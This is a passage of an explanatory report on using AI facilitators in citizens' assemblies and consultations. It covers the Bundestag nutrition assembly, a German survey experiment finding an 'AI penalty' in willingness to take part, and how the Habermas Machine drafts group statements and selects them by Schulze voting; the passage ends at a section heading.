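# AI facilitators in public deliberation: how people judge their summaries, argument maps and fact-checks, and what this does to legitimacy

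## Deliberation, legitimacy and the facilitator's work

Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh reasons and information on a public question before they reach a collective judgement. Public bodies organise it in many forms, including online consultations open to anyone and mini-publics. A mini-public is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, that deliberates on a question and reports its conclusions. Citizens' assemblies are the best-known kind.

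All of these need people to keep the discussion fair, read what participants write and organise the results. An AI facilitator is an AI system that does some of this work but does not make the decision. Many recent ones use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and can read, write and transform text on request. Organisers of assemblies and consultations are starting to use AI facilitators to summarise contributions, map arguments and check facts. How the public judges these systems does not always match how well they do these jobs.

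### A citizens' assembly from lottery to vote

In May 2023 the German parliament, the Bundestag, set up its first citizens' assembly, which was called "Nutrition in Transition" and dealt with food policy. It is a useful example because its design was fairly ordinary and its organisers documented it closely.

In June the president of the Bundestag, Bärbel Bas, invited 19,327 people from 82 municipalities, all picked at random. Only 2,220, about one in nine, wanted to take part, and people who volunteer for nine sessions on food policy are unlikely to be typical. So an algorithm put together 1,000 possible assemblies of 160 volunteers, each matching the population on federal state, size of municipality, gender, age, education and attitude to vegetarian or vegan food. Bas then drew one of these assemblies by lottery, according to *Citizens' assembly on nutrition randomly selected* (2023), on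 a German website that campaigns for such assemblies. Members received 100 euros for each day in person and 50 for each online session, according to *Citizens' assembly on nutrition decided* on the same website.

The *How to guides* from the British participation charity Involve divide what happens next into learning, deliberation and decision. In Berlin these stages overlapped. At the opening weekend, experts explained how Germans produce, sell and eat food, and the members chose to work on labelling, animal welfare and affordability. Three online evenings followed, each with expert talks and then small groups. In November the members questioned 17 members of parliament and went on excursions. On one excursion, they had to fill a supermarket basket with dinner for a family of four for at most nine euros. In three more online sessions, they turned nine "baskets of measures" into concrete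 proposals, according to the Bundestag's *Citizens’ Assembly on Nutrition*.

The assembly spent most of its last weekend, in January 2024, drafting. The Bundestag's *Kurzbericht Neunte Sitzung des Bürgerrates Ernährung im Wandel* (2024), the organisers' short record, describes posters that showed each draft beside comments from the assembly's scientific advisers. Small groups reworked the texts, the full assembly voted on changes by show of hands, and after dinner an editorial group of moderators and four citizens polished the wording. The next morning a moderator read every text aloud and the members voted by secret ballot. Two drafts on sugary drinks, one for a levy and one against, each failed to win half the votes. Members then ranked the proposals, and the top nine went to the Bundestag. Free lunches for all children in kindergartens and schools ranked first.

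### What the facilitators do, and why numbers hurt

The Bundestag's *Detailkonzept* (2023), the plan for the assembly, provided for two lead moderators, 20 table moderators and 20 assistants. That is 42 people for 160 members, or roughly one for every four.

The moderators' visible job was at the table. Under the plan, they were to leave the early discussions open and steer towards answers for parliament only later. They were also to avoid smoothing over differences, which happens when only points shared by a broad majority move on to the next round. They were to learn to pick up a conflict and keep it in view instead of turning it straight into a consensus.

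The rest of the work was closer to clerical, and there was a lot of it. In the first online sessions, 20 groups of eight would write their points in the outer ring of a digital whiteboard, then condense the main points, including conflicts, into a middle ring. An editorial team of citizens would sort the contents of the middle rings into goals, instruments, ideas, reasons, open questions and conflicts. In later sessions, an editorial team would watch all the groups at once, find those working on similar recommendations and have them compare notes. Fact-checkers, preferably doctoral students and other university researchers, would look up claims when groups asked. Questions they could not answer in time would go to the assembly's online platform.

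Even at this size, nobody could follow every discussion. According to the plan, the full assembly would get only glimpses of the table discussions, perhaps four or five individual voices, and no complete overview. Members therefore depended on someone else's summary of what people at the other 19 tables had said.

In their evaluation, *Wissenschaftliche Evaluation Bürgerrat „Ernährung im Wandel“*, Sack and Freier (2024) list impartial, attentive moderation that structured the discussion among the reasons why the assembly produced concrete and reasoned recommendations. They also note heavy effort and time pressure. According to a Commons Library guide to facilitation, a facilitator of public deliberation helps to protect the legitimacy of the process as well as helping people to feel heard.

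The work of each job grows at a different rate as more people take part. Table moderation grows in proportion to the number of participants, so with the same staffing, 10,000 people would need 1,250 tables and 2,500 moderators and assistants. Comparing notes between groups can grow much faster. Twenty groups make 190 pairs to compare, and 1,250 groups make about 780,000. Staff avoid most of these comparisons by sorting notes into categories, but somebody must first read enough of the material to choose the categories, and must revise them when later comments don't fit. Fact-checking probably grows more slowly, since many people repeat the same claim, provided someone notices the repetition.

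In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) put the typical citizens' assembly at 50 to 200 people and describe a standing trade-off between meaningful deliberation for a few and superficial participation for many. They argue that software that clusters and summarises thousands of contributions could replace the teams who now read, categorise and distil them, so that each further participant would require some computing but hardly any labour. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, make a similar case using the political scientist James Fishkin's "trilemma", the difficulty of having political equality, mass inclusion and real deliberation all at once. A national vote offers equality and inclusion with little deliberation, while an assembly of 160 offers deliberation and equality but leaves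 nearly everyone out.

The argument from cost is hard to dispute, but quality is less certain. Enríquez and colleagues themselves warn that LLM summaries often underrepresent minority viewpoints.

### One comment, three jobs

Suppose that someone in a consultation on food policy writes the following (the comment is invented):

> School lunch should be free for every child. In my daughter's class some children go without, because their parents are ashamed to apply for the subsidy. Sweden has had free lunches for decades.

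Information processing means condensing, highlighting and aggregating what participants have said, and each of these loses something. If a facilitator condenses this comment together with 400 similar ones, it may reduce it to half a sentence about the stigma of asking for help and leave out the daughter's class. Highlighting would present the comment whole, as a good statement of a reason that others share, but leave out what the other 400 people wrote. Aggregation would add one to the tally in favour without recording the reason.

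An argument map is a diagram or data structure that shows claims and which of them support or oppose which. Here the top claim is that lunch should be free for every child. The point about shame supports it only through a step the writer left out, that a subsidy parents must apply for will miss some of the children who need it. Whoever draws the map has to decide whether to include that step. The example of Sweden supports the claim by suggesting that the policy is workable. Another participant then objects that free lunches for all would spend public money on families who can pay. This objection attaches to the top claim, and the missing step answers it by giving a reason against limiting free lunches to the poor. A summary could easily list both points without showing that one answers the other.

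Fact-checking means testing a factual claim against evidence and reporting the result to participants. The first sentence of the comment is a value judgement, which evidence alone cannot settle. The sentence about Sweden can be checked by looking up the law to see which school years it covers and since when. An outsider cannot verify the claim about the daughter's class, but research on how many eligible families fail to claim the subsidy would bear on the general point. A fact-checker therefore has to choose what to check before reaching any verdict, and participants may object to that choice as well as to the verdict.

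People have proposed many other uses for AI in deliberation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, drew up twelve tasks for a survey experiment in Germany, including selecting a balanced set of participants, flagging disruptive behaviour, translating, and playing an opponent. They classed summarising, highlighting, mapping and aggregating as information and argument processing, and fact-checking as moderation of discussion. Other proposals would have an LLM simplify the learning materials, suggest questions for the experts, raise objections when a group agrees too quickly, or retell the results for different audiences.

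### Sorting what people wrote, or writing something new

Software did part of this work before LLMs arrived. On platforms such as Pol.is and Remesh, participants submit short statements and react to one another's, usually by voting. Machine learning then groups people who vote alike, and the platform shows which statements divide the groups and which win support across them. The meaning of the statements hardly affects the grouping. Tessler and colleagues see it as a weakness that these platforms make little use of the content of what people write or the reasons they give.

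An LLM can produce sentences that no participant wrote. Tessler and colleagues discuss at length the Habermas Machine, an experimental system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It generates candidate group statements from the participants' written opinions, predicts how each participant would rank these new statements, and returns the winner of this simulated election.

A sorting tool can make the comment about lunches hard to find or group it with comments it doesn't belong with, but anyone who finds it will read the author's own words. A generating tool can misstate the comment, for example as "Participants wanted free lunches for children from poor families", which is fluent and plausible but reverses the author's point. Human editors run the same risk, and the editorial group in Berlin wrote new text late on a Saturday evening. But four of those editors were members of the assembly,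 and everyone heard the result before voting on it. Tessler and colleagues accept that the opacity and unpredictability of language models can undermine the legitimacy of what they produce. They propose building principles of fairness into the system's design and then monitoring whether it follows them.

### What legitimacy means

Perceived legitimacy is the extent to which people regard a procedure and its outcome as rightful and worth accepting. Normative legitimacy is the extent to which the procedure and its outcome deserve acceptance by a stated standard, whatever people think of them. The two can differ, since people may trust a rigged lottery if nobody detects the rigging and distrust an honest one if they believe it is rigged. Surveys and experiments measure perceptions, so a claim about normative legitimacy also needs an argument for the standard.

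Legitimacy can also come from who takes part in a process (input legitimacy), how the procedure runs (throughput legitimacy) and what it produces (output legitimacy). The nutrition assembly shows how much these three can differ within one process.

The assembly's throughput looks strong. Evaluators at the University of Wuppertal, who count 157 members rather than 160, concluded that it had fulfilled its task. According to *Citizens' assembly has proven its worth* (2024), 96 per cent of participants called it a positive personal experience, and four-fifths of the wider public thought setting it up was a good idea. The input was weaker than the careful lottery suggests, because migrants were underrepresented. Public approval was high despite this gap, but many respondents had probably never heard of it.

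The assembly fell short on output. In February 2025 the Bundestag's food committee reported that it had found no majority for anything beyond acknowledging the recommendations, and an early end to the legislative period cut off further work. A year later the governing parties, the CDU/CSU and the SPD, voted down a minimum age of 16 for energy drinks, one of the nine recommendations. *Ideas on nutrition not implemented before election* (2025), a page since updated, reports both events. How serious this failure is depends on the standard applied. Bas had said on the day of the lottery that members of parliament would decide which recommendations to implement, and by that standard they were free to decline. Petra Pau, then a vice-president of the Bundestag, expected more of them and thought it wrong that parliament had not seriously considered the proposals. The survey of the public dates from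 2024, before the outcome was known, so it cannot show whether approval later fell.

An AI facilitator directly affects throughput, because it changes how the procedure runs, but it may have other effects too. People who distrust AI may turn down the invitation, which would make the assembly less representative of the population. This would reduce its legitimacy both by normative standards and in public opinion. People who dislike the result may also find it easier to reject if a machine helped write it. That would weaken losers' consent, which is the willingness of people who did not get the outcome they wanted to accept the decision as fair.

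Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue that technical usefulness does not automatically bring public acceptance, because deliberation also gives people voice and recognition, and an AI mediator may weaken their sense of both. Their experiment found an "AI penalty" in which people were less willing to take part, and expected lower quality, when they read that AI rather than a human would do a task. An AI facilitator that summarises, maps and checks as well as the staff in Berlin did, or better, could therefore still lower the assembly's legitimacy if people do not accept it.

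## The German experiment that compared AI and human facilitators task by task

The evidence for the AI penalty comes from a survey that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch ran in Germany between 11 and 18 February 2025. In it, 1,850 adults read short descriptions of tasks in an online deliberation and answered the same questions after each one. They did not deliberate or use an AI system during the survey. People were randomly shown either a version that gave the task to AI tools or one that gave it to human moderators. Apart from small changes of wording, the versions were otherwise identical, so a systematic difference in the answers must come from whether the task was given to AI or to humans.

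### Twelve descriptions, six to a person

The respondents belonged to an online panel run by Ipsos, a market research company. Quotas for age, gender, region and education kept the sample close to the adult population. The questionnaire took about 15 minutes and included three attention checks, and the researchers dropped the 97 people who failed at least two. Despite the quotas, the survey may understate how wary the public is of AI, because people who sign up for online surveys are probably more at ease with computers than people who don't.

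The twelve tasks fall into four groups. The table paraphrases what respondents read about each.

| Group | Task | What the AI tools or human moderators would do |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and selection | Balanced participation | Select a diverse set of participants and give different views equal weight |
| | Topic identification | Find topics by looking for trends and recurring concerns |
| Information and argument processing | Content summarisation | Summarise contributions so that participants get an overview |
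| | Argument highlighting | Pick out the key arguments |
| | Argument structuring | Map arguments and find areas of agreement |
| | Opinion aggregation | Combine opinions and preferences to reflect collective decisions |
| Discussion moderation | Fact-checking | Check claims and summarise material |
| | Disruption detection | Flag disruptive behaviour and promote inclusivity |
| | Tone and authenticity | Analyse sentiment and map the discussion to keep it diverse |
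| Discussion facilitation | Gamification | Emphasise selected arguments or add game features |
| | Translation support | Help people take part across language barriers |
| | Role-play | Present opposing perspectives |

Each person saw six of these tasks, three with the AI label and three with the human one. That produced 11,100 ratings, or about 462 for each task under each label. Nobody rated the same task twice, so different people judged AI and human fact-checking.

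The descriptions praised AI and human facilitators in the same terms. Respondents read that the facilitator would give participants "accurate and accessible information", or would aggregate opinions "effectively and transparently". People who rated the AI lower therefore either disbelieved the description or objected to AI for some reason other than the quality of its work, and the ratings do not distinguish between the two.

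After each description came a question on willingness, which Jungherr and Rauchfleisch adapted from earlier research on who wants to deliberate. It asked how interested people would be in taking part in "such a session" if they had the chance, from 1 ("Not at all interested") to 7 ("Extremely interested"). Respondents then rated their agreement with five statements, also from 1 to 7:

- People like me would find it hard to be heard (reversed for scoring)
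- The best policy would be easy to find
- Both the discussion and the policymaking would be fair
- I trust the process
- Many different opinions would have room

The index of expected deliberative quality is the average of responses to the five statements. Most of the statements concern how the procedure runs, so the index is a rough measure of perceived throughput legitimacy, though the statement about the best policy solution concerns output legitimacy. The researchers report the penalty only for the whole index. Results for each statement would have been useful because the researchers' theory is about voice and recognition, and a penalty on the first statement would support it more directly than a penalty on the second.

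### How large the penalty is

Across all twelve tasks, the AI label lowered willingness by 0.30 points on the seven-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.34) and expected quality by 0.29 points (0.26 to 0.32). The statistical models account for some people rating everything highly and for some tasks being more popular than others. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch registered the comparison in advance without predicting its direction, but this hardly matters because both intervals are far from zero.

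The 0.30 drop in willingness is small relative to the spread of answers. Their standard deviation was 1.98, so the label lowered the average by about 0.15 standard deviations. Ratings of expected quality varied less, and the label shifted their average by about 0.23 standard deviations.

The effect looks larger in percentages. When the researchers split the willingness scale at its midpoint, the share of people interested in taking part fell from 47.4 per cent with human facilitators to 40.0 per cent with AI. The share rating quality above the midpoint fell from 56.9 to 47.5 per cent. Both drops reflect the same modest shift in answers, because the average is close to 4, the middle of the scale, and many people answered near it, so a small shift moves a lot of them across the midpoint. An organiser who needs a yes or a no may care more about the percentages, since the share of interested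 people falls by roughly a sixth.

In the same model, willingness was 0.13 higher for each extra point of political interest on a seven-point scale, and 0.20 higher for each extra point of "need for cognition", the enjoyment of hard thinking. The 0.30 drop in willingness under the AI label was about as large as the difference between two people 1.5 points apart in need for cognition, or nearly 40 years apart in age, with older people less willing.

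Income, education and the number of young children at home had no detectable effect on willingness to take part, and people in full-time work were slightly more willing than others, contrary to what theories of participation based on time and money predict. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suspect that this is because saying yes in a survey commits people to nothing. Time and money may start to matter only when people have to spend them. If so, the survey may not show who would actually turn up, or whether the AI penalty would carry over to attendance.

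### Which tasks people would rather leave to humans

When Jungherr and Rauchfleisch compared the AI and human labels task by task, people seemed especially hesitant about AI in the four tasks that involved processing information and arguments. Scholars and practitioners tend to think AI could help deliberation most with these tasks. For fact-checking, respondents rated AI about the same as human facilitators. The researchers found this odd because they considered the AI of the time less suited to identifying and correcting facts than to processing information.

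Only half of this contrast comes from survey data. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch took the expert view from the academic literature rather than asking a sample of experts to rate the twelve tasks. The ranking of fact-checking below summarising is their own judgement, which they introduce with "arguably". Judging whether that ranking was right in 2025, or is right now, requires evidence about what the systems can do.

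The survey half is also less firm than the averages suggest. In the preprint, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch describe the task comparison as exploratory and not preregistered. They had not hypothesized that fact-checking would escape the penalty, but noticed the pattern after plotting and testing the twelve pairs of averages. People who compare twelve tasks on two outcomes will usually find some pattern. The researchers applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which tightens the test for significance when there are many comparisons. This guards against finding differences that don't exist, but not against missing real ones, which is the risk in claiming parity on fact-checking.

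That error could easily arise with the willingness ratings. With about 462 ratings on each side and a standard deviation of 1.98, the margin of error on the willingness gap for a single task is roughly a quarter of a point, only slightly smaller than the average penalty of 0.30. If the true penalty were 0.30 for all twelve tasks, about four would still fail an ordinary significance test by chance, and a few more would fail the stricter one. For expected quality, the margin is about 0.17, and only about one task in twelve would fail. Equal quality ratings for AI and human fact-checking are therefore much better evidence of a real exception than equal willingness ratings.

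A better check on the puzzle is to test whether the penalty for fact-checking is smaller than the penalty for another task, such as summarising. A significant gap for one task and an insignificant gap for another do not establish that the two gaps differ. By the same rough arithmetic, the penalties for two single tasks would have to differ by about 0.36 on willingness or 0.24 on quality for this sample to detect the difference. Comparing fact-checking with the average of the four information tasks is more powerful, and a difference of about 0.19 on quality would be enough. If people apply no penalty to AI fact-checking and a full one to AI summaries, this sample is large enough to detect it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch do not report such a test, and their main models estimate a single penalty for all twelve tasks.

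### A high mark for AI or a low one for humans

Even if the parity is real, it has two possible explanations. People might trust AI to check facts as much as they trust humans to do most other jobs, or they might rate human moderators poorly as fact-checkers, so that AI only had to match a low score. In the first case, participants would consider it safe for an organiser to give AI the fact-checking. In the second, they might be unhappy with either and prefer that the organiser hire specialists.

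Jungherr and Rauchfleisch report that people rated AI and human fact-checking similarly, which fits both explanations. They plot the average rating for each task without printing the numbers, and they discuss the gaps between the AI and human ratings rather than how high the ratings were. In their preprint, they write that respondents saw AI fact-checking as "unproblematic", but a small gap justifies that word only if the ratings were also decent. It is therefore unclear why the ratings were similar. The researchers have posted their replication data, and comparing the human fact-checking score with the human scores on other tasks would help a lot in finding out.

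The survey's wording gives some reason to suspect that respondents rated humans low on fact-checking. The humans in the fact-checking description are "human moderators", the same people who keep order and summarise, whereas the plan for the nutrition assembly had separate fact-checkers. A respondent might reasonably doubt that a discussion moderator knows enough about nutrition or school law to correct anyone. The survey gave humans a specialist title only for translation ("human translators"). A version with "human fact-checkers" or "researchers" might well have produced a penalty for AI. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

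A second difficulty is that the task descriptions overlap. The fact-checking facilitator would also "summarize material", so people who accepted AI for that task accepted some AI summarising as well. The argument-mapping facilitator would also "guide discussions toward collaborative decision-making". Someone could welcome a diagram of who disagrees with whom and still dislike a machine that steers the group towards agreement. The facilitator who aggregates opinions would "reflect collective decisions", which comes close to announcing the result.

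So the pattern might depend less on whether a task is information processing or fact-checking than on how much influence its description gives the facilitator over the group's conclusion. Content summarisation doesn't fit this explanation well, because its description mentions only an overview and people still preferred humans. Other explanations are possible, and we would need evidence from outside this survey to choose between them.

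### Who marks AI down

Before the experiment, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch registered hypotheses about which people would react worse to AI. They measured six attitudes and experiences on seven-point scales and estimated how the AI penalty changed with each.

The scale for AI risks covers job losses, military escalation, loss of control over our lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence. The scale for AI benefits covers economic growth, defence, crisis planning, communication between parties and voters, and help against existential threats. Another scale measures anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to non-human things. It has four statements, which say that AI could develop a sense of humour, a unique personality, consciousness, and a sense of morals and ethics. To measure experience, people reported how often they used AI at work and in their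 spare time. Two further scales cover technology in general, one with statements about productivity and managing time, and the other with statements about stress and distraction.

The table shows the average score for each scale and how much one extra point changed the effect of the AI label. A negative number means a larger penalty.

| Attitude or experience | Average (standard deviation) | Change in effect on willingness | Change in effect on quality |
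|---|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 4.58 (1.33) | −0.125 | −0.139 |
| AI benefits | 3.76 (1.35) | +0.074 | +0.104 |
| AI anthropomorphism | 3.18 (1.54) | +0.100 | +0.118 |
| AI experience | 2.72 (1.66) | +0.035 | +0.004 (not significant) |
| Technology benefits | 4.63 (1.38) | +0.002 (not significant) | −0.011 (not significant) |
| Technology risks | 3.65 (1.43) | −0.003 (not significant) | +0.002 (not significant) |

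A worked example makes these numbers easier to read. For someone with average scores on everything, the AI label changes willingness by −0.296. To find the effect for anybody else, take the person's distance from the average on each scale, multiply it by the number in the table, and add the results:

effect on willingness = −0.296 − 0.125 × (AI risks) + 0.074 × (AI benefits) + 0.100 × (anthropomorphism)

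A sceptic who is one standard deviation above average on AI risks and one below on both AI benefits and anthropomorphism would score about 5.9 on risks, 2.4 on benefits and 1.6 on anthropomorphism. This person is worried but not extreme. The sum is −0.296 − 0.166 − 0.100 − 0.154, or about −0.72. For an enthusiast with the opposite profile, the last three terms change sign and the total is about +0.12, a small advantage for AI. For expected quality, the totals are about −0.80 for the sceptic and +0.21 for the enthusiast.

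The penalty among sceptics is more than twice the average. Enthusiasts are slightly more willing to take part when AI facilitates, but the difference is so small that it is safer to say they show no penalty than that they prefer AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch similarly conclude that people with favourable views of AI treat AI facilitation largely like human facilitation.

In places the researchers go further and write that people who see large benefits in AI are more willing to join a session with AI than one with humans. Their coefficients do not support this for people who are average in other respects. Even giving the highest possible answer to every statement about benefits would offset only 0.24 points of the 0.296-point penalty. Low fear of AI can cancel the penalty, but this would take a risk score of about 2.2, far below the average of 4.6. Removing the penalty generally takes a combination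 of favourable attitudes, so the average effect stays negative in a fairly worried population.

None of the statements about risks and benefits mentions deliberation, yet a person's view of AI in the army or the labour market predicts how they react to AI that summarises comments on school lunches. This is inconvenient for organisers, because better summaries will not change what people think about military AI. The experiment did not randomly assign these attitudes, so the results show that worried people apply a larger penalty, but not that reassuring them about AI would shrink it. A third trait, such as a general distrust of institutions, might explain both the worry and the larger penalty.

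People who think AI could become conscious applied a smaller penalty to AI facilitators, even with their views on AI's risks and benefits held constant. One possible reason is that they find it easier to imagine AI listening to them, though the survey did not measure that.

Frequent AI users were only slightly less put off from taking part than other people, and they expected no better quality. The penalty may therefore not fade as more people use AI at work, though comparing people with different levels of experience is a poor substitute for following the same people as they gain it.

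Among people with the same attitudes to AI, general attitudes to technology made no difference to how they reacted to AI facilitation. Those who find their phones stressful, for example, reacted no worse than those who don't. The estimates are close to zero and precise enough to rule out all but a tiny effect of this kind. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that broad attitudes to technology do not systematically shape the reaction to AI facilitation, but their models could miss an indirect effect. The researchers themselves expect that many people, having no direct contact with AI, base their opinion of it on their opinion of technology. If so, someone who dislikes technology may penalise AI facilitation because that dislike extends to AI, and a model that holds attitudes to AI constant will not show this.

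In the worked example, the gap between the sceptic's and the enthusiast's willingness to take part is 0.84 points wider with AI facilitation than with human facilitation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this a new "deliberative divide", meaning that participation would depend on attitudes to AI as well as on older inequalities.

### What unwilling people wrote

The survey ended with an open question for everyone who had given at least one AI session one of the two lowest scores for willingness. This group included 761 people, or 41 per cent of the sample. Forty-five per cent of them gave distrust or fear of AI as a reason, and 13 per cent wrote that they preferred dealing with humans.

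Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not sort the answers by hand. They had GPT-4o mini, a small LLM from OpenAI, put them into categories, so an AI system did some information processing on complaints about AI doing information processing. This is a common and often reasonable way to handle hundreds of short texts. But the main category is broad. "I don't think it would get my point" and "these machines will control us all" are different objections, and an organiser would have to answer them differently. (Both sentences are invented.)

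The researchers take the answers as evidence that the penalty is mainly due to fundamental concerns about whether AI is a trustworthy and desirable partner in deliberation. That seems too strong. The two categories cover at most 58 per cent of the group, so at least two in five gave neither reason. Some may not want to spend an evening discussing policy, whoever runs the session. The researchers also put the question only to people who had rejected an AI session. Without the reasons of people who rejected a session with human moderators, it is hard to say how much of the reluctance is about AI. The experiment itself is a better guide. The AI label lowered the share of people who were interested from 47 to 40 per cent, but even with human moderators, more than half did not express interest.

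### Judging a facilitator by its description

Nobody in this survey saw an AI summary, so the results cannot show whether people would like one. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch present this as a strength, because people have to decide whether to join a deliberation before they have any experience of it, and those who dislike the idea never find out how well it works. Experiments miss these people if everyone in them has already agreed to take part. That may be one reason the German result seems to conflict with the trials of the Habermas Machine, in which participants often preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator.

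The argument is sound, but a real invitation would look different from the survey. The letter to the nutrition assembly came from the president of the Bundestag, and members were paid for each session. People might barely notice a line about software for summaries alongside the topic, the dates and the pay. In the survey, each description was about one task and who would do it, and people read six of them, some with AI and some with humans. By the third or fourth, many had probably guessed what was being compared. Some may then have exaggerated a preference they would otherwise hardly have felt. Analyzing only each person's first rating would avoid most of this problem.

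Stated interest is also a poor predictor of behaviour. Nearly half of the German respondents were interested in a session with human facilitators, while only about one in nine people invited to the nutrition assembly wanted to take part. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the assembly involved nine sessions and the survey described a single hypothetical one. Still, most people who express interest in a survey would not come, and it is unknown whether the AI label would deter those who would. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest sending real invitations and counting who accepts, which would be a far better test and could also show whether explaining more fully what the AI does reduces the penalty.

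The choice between AI and human moderators was somewhat artificial because respondents could compare them as if both were equally available. In a consultation with 10,000 participants, organisers might not be able to afford human summaries of everything, and the realistic alternative to an AI summary would be a much cruder one or none. Many organisers would also have staff check the AI's output, which the descriptions leave out. People who prefer a human to an AI might still prefer an AI with a human editor to having nobody read the comments. The survey does not compare AI summaries, with or without a human editor, to these weaker alternatives.

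The experiment also does not distinguish between kinds of AI. The descriptions mention "AI tools" and what they would achieve, but not whether the tools sort participants' own words or write new text. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge that people might react differently to the two, particularly in how far they feel in control of their own contributions. Respondents had to imagine a system for themselves, and in February 2025 many would have pictured a chatbot, possibly a poor one. The researchers expect attitudes to change but do not know in which direction. People could come to resent AI more as it takes jobs, like it more as it brings benefits, or get so used to it that they stop noticing it.

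### Looking for the penalty in other countries

All the respondents lived in Germany, and countries differ in how warmly people regard AI. No one seems to have published a replication of the twelve-task design in another country. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), an experiment on election campaigning by the same two researchers, comes closest. They surveyed 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom, and described to them a campaign that wanted to talk to people about a political issue it considered important. The description varied at random whether the conversation partner was a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

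As in the German experiment, people judged a described encounter they had not had, and a randomly assigned label indicated whether AI was involved. The researchers measured six outcomes. In both countries, the AI label made people see the contact as more threatening to their freedom to form opinions, less acceptable and less beneficial. It also made them more inclined to avoid future contact with campaigns and lowered their opinion of the organisation responsible. The dislike of AI in political conversation is therefore not limited to Germany.

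The AI label made practically no difference to the sixth outcome, willingness to take part, in either country. This outcome matters most for recruitment, and German respondents had applied a clear penalty to AI on it. In the United States, the question may have been too insensitive to show an effect. Few people may want to talk to a campaign of any kind, and the aim of persuading people did not reduce willingness there either. British respondents, however, were less willing to take part when the campaign wanted to persuade them. The question could therefore detect reluctance in the United Kingdom, so insensitivity does not explain the result there.

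AI put Germans off deliberating but did not put Americans or Britons off talking to a campaign. This may be because people reasonably expect more of a facilitator, which decides how 159 others will hear a person's view, than of a campaign chatbot, which talks to one person who can close the window. Differences between the countries, or the year between the surveys, could also explain it. Until somebody repeats the German experiment abroad, it is safer to expect a lower opinion of AI facilitation in other countries than to expect willingness to take part to fall as much as it did in Germany.

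## How AI summarises contributions and drafts group statements, and how people rate them

The Germans who gave AI summaries lower ratings in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey had not read any. In other studies, people read real AI texts and mostly rated them favourably. Those texts were produced in two ways. In the simpler method, an LLM reads a large number of comments and writes a single summary. The other method, the Habermas Machine, drafts several possible statements for a small group and holds a simulated election to choose one.

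### Summarising in one pass

In the simple method, staff give an LLM the question, the comments and an instruction, such as to write a balanced summary for policymakers. The LLM does not count the comments unless asked to, and no step checks that the summary reflects each one. If 400 of 1,000 people write about the shame of applying for a lunch subsidy and three write about allergies, the summary may or may not mention allergies, and nobody can look up why.

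A prompt can settle some of this in advance. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) includes one for an LLM that writes a group's "consensus view". The LLM must label each opinion as agreeing, disagreeing or unclear, count the labels, and take a position in favour if more than half agree. The text must still draw on the arguments in all valid opinions. If six people are in favour and four against, the group's "consensus" is therefore in favour. An organiser who copies this prompt adopts majority rule, perhaps without noticing.

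### Choosing a statement by simulated election

In the Habermas Machine, the voting rule is a separate piece of software that anyone can inspect. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a procedure for groups of about five:

1. Each member privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
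2. An LLM reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A smaller model, called a reward model, estimates how much each member would agree with each candidate. Sorting these scores gives a predicted ranking for each member.
4. The Schulze method, a way of counting ranked votes, combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. Members rank these themselves and write critiques of the one that comes top.
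6. The system drafts and selects new statements in the light of the critiques, and members rank those too.

Members never talk to each other. This is "caucus mediation", after the practice of mediators who meet each party in private.

The reward model learned from rankings that earlier participants had made, which the researchers split into pairs. If a person's scores for statements A and B are *r*(A) and *r*(B), the model puts the probability that the person prefers A at

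e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

To see how the count works, suppose five people discuss school lunches and the LLM drafts three statements. Statement A supports free lunches for every child. Statement B supports free lunches in primary schools and a subsidy for poorer families after that. Statement C supports only the subsidy.

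| Members | Predicted ranking |
|---|---|
| Two | A, B, C |
| Two | C, B, A |
| One | B, A, C |

The Schulze method compares the statements two at a time. B beats A by three to two, because C's two supporters prefer B to A. B also beats C by three to two, because A's two supporters prefer B to C. B, the compromise, therefore wins under this rule, although only one person puts it first. Counting only first choices would have produced a tie between A and C. The common form of ranked-choice voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first choices in each round, would have eliminated B and then elected A.

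Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose three people rank the statements A, B, C, two rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by five to two, B beats C by five to two, and C beats A by four to three. With three statements, the Schulze method sets aside the closest contest, so A wins. With more statements, it compares chains of victories and judges each chain by its narrowest victory. The method also prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which matters when an LLM writes all the candidates.

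A wrong prediction can change which statement wins. In the five-person example, if the reward model predicts A, B, C instead of B, A, C for the person in the middle, A beats both rivals by three to two, and the system returns free lunches for everyone. The members' own votes offer some protection, but only among the statements they see. In their later paper on Fishkin's trilemma, Tessler and colleagues warn that a reward model may predict less accurately for people who write non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. They suggest letting members see and correct the predictions.

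Even perfect predictions would not guarantee a compromise. If three people really prefer A, B, C and two prefer C, B, A, the Schulze method elects A, which two of the five like least, although nobody ranks B last. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has properly defined what it means for such a voting rule to find common ground. It bases its own definition on the "proportional veto core" from voting theory, in which, roughly, any bloc of participants can veto a share of the possible statements in proportion to the bloc's size. In this example, the bloc of two can veto one statement and chooses A, and the bloc of three can also veto only one and chooses C, which leaves B. The Habermas Machine keeps the counting separate from the writing, so organisers could replace the Schulze method with a rule of this kind.

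### What happened in the experiments

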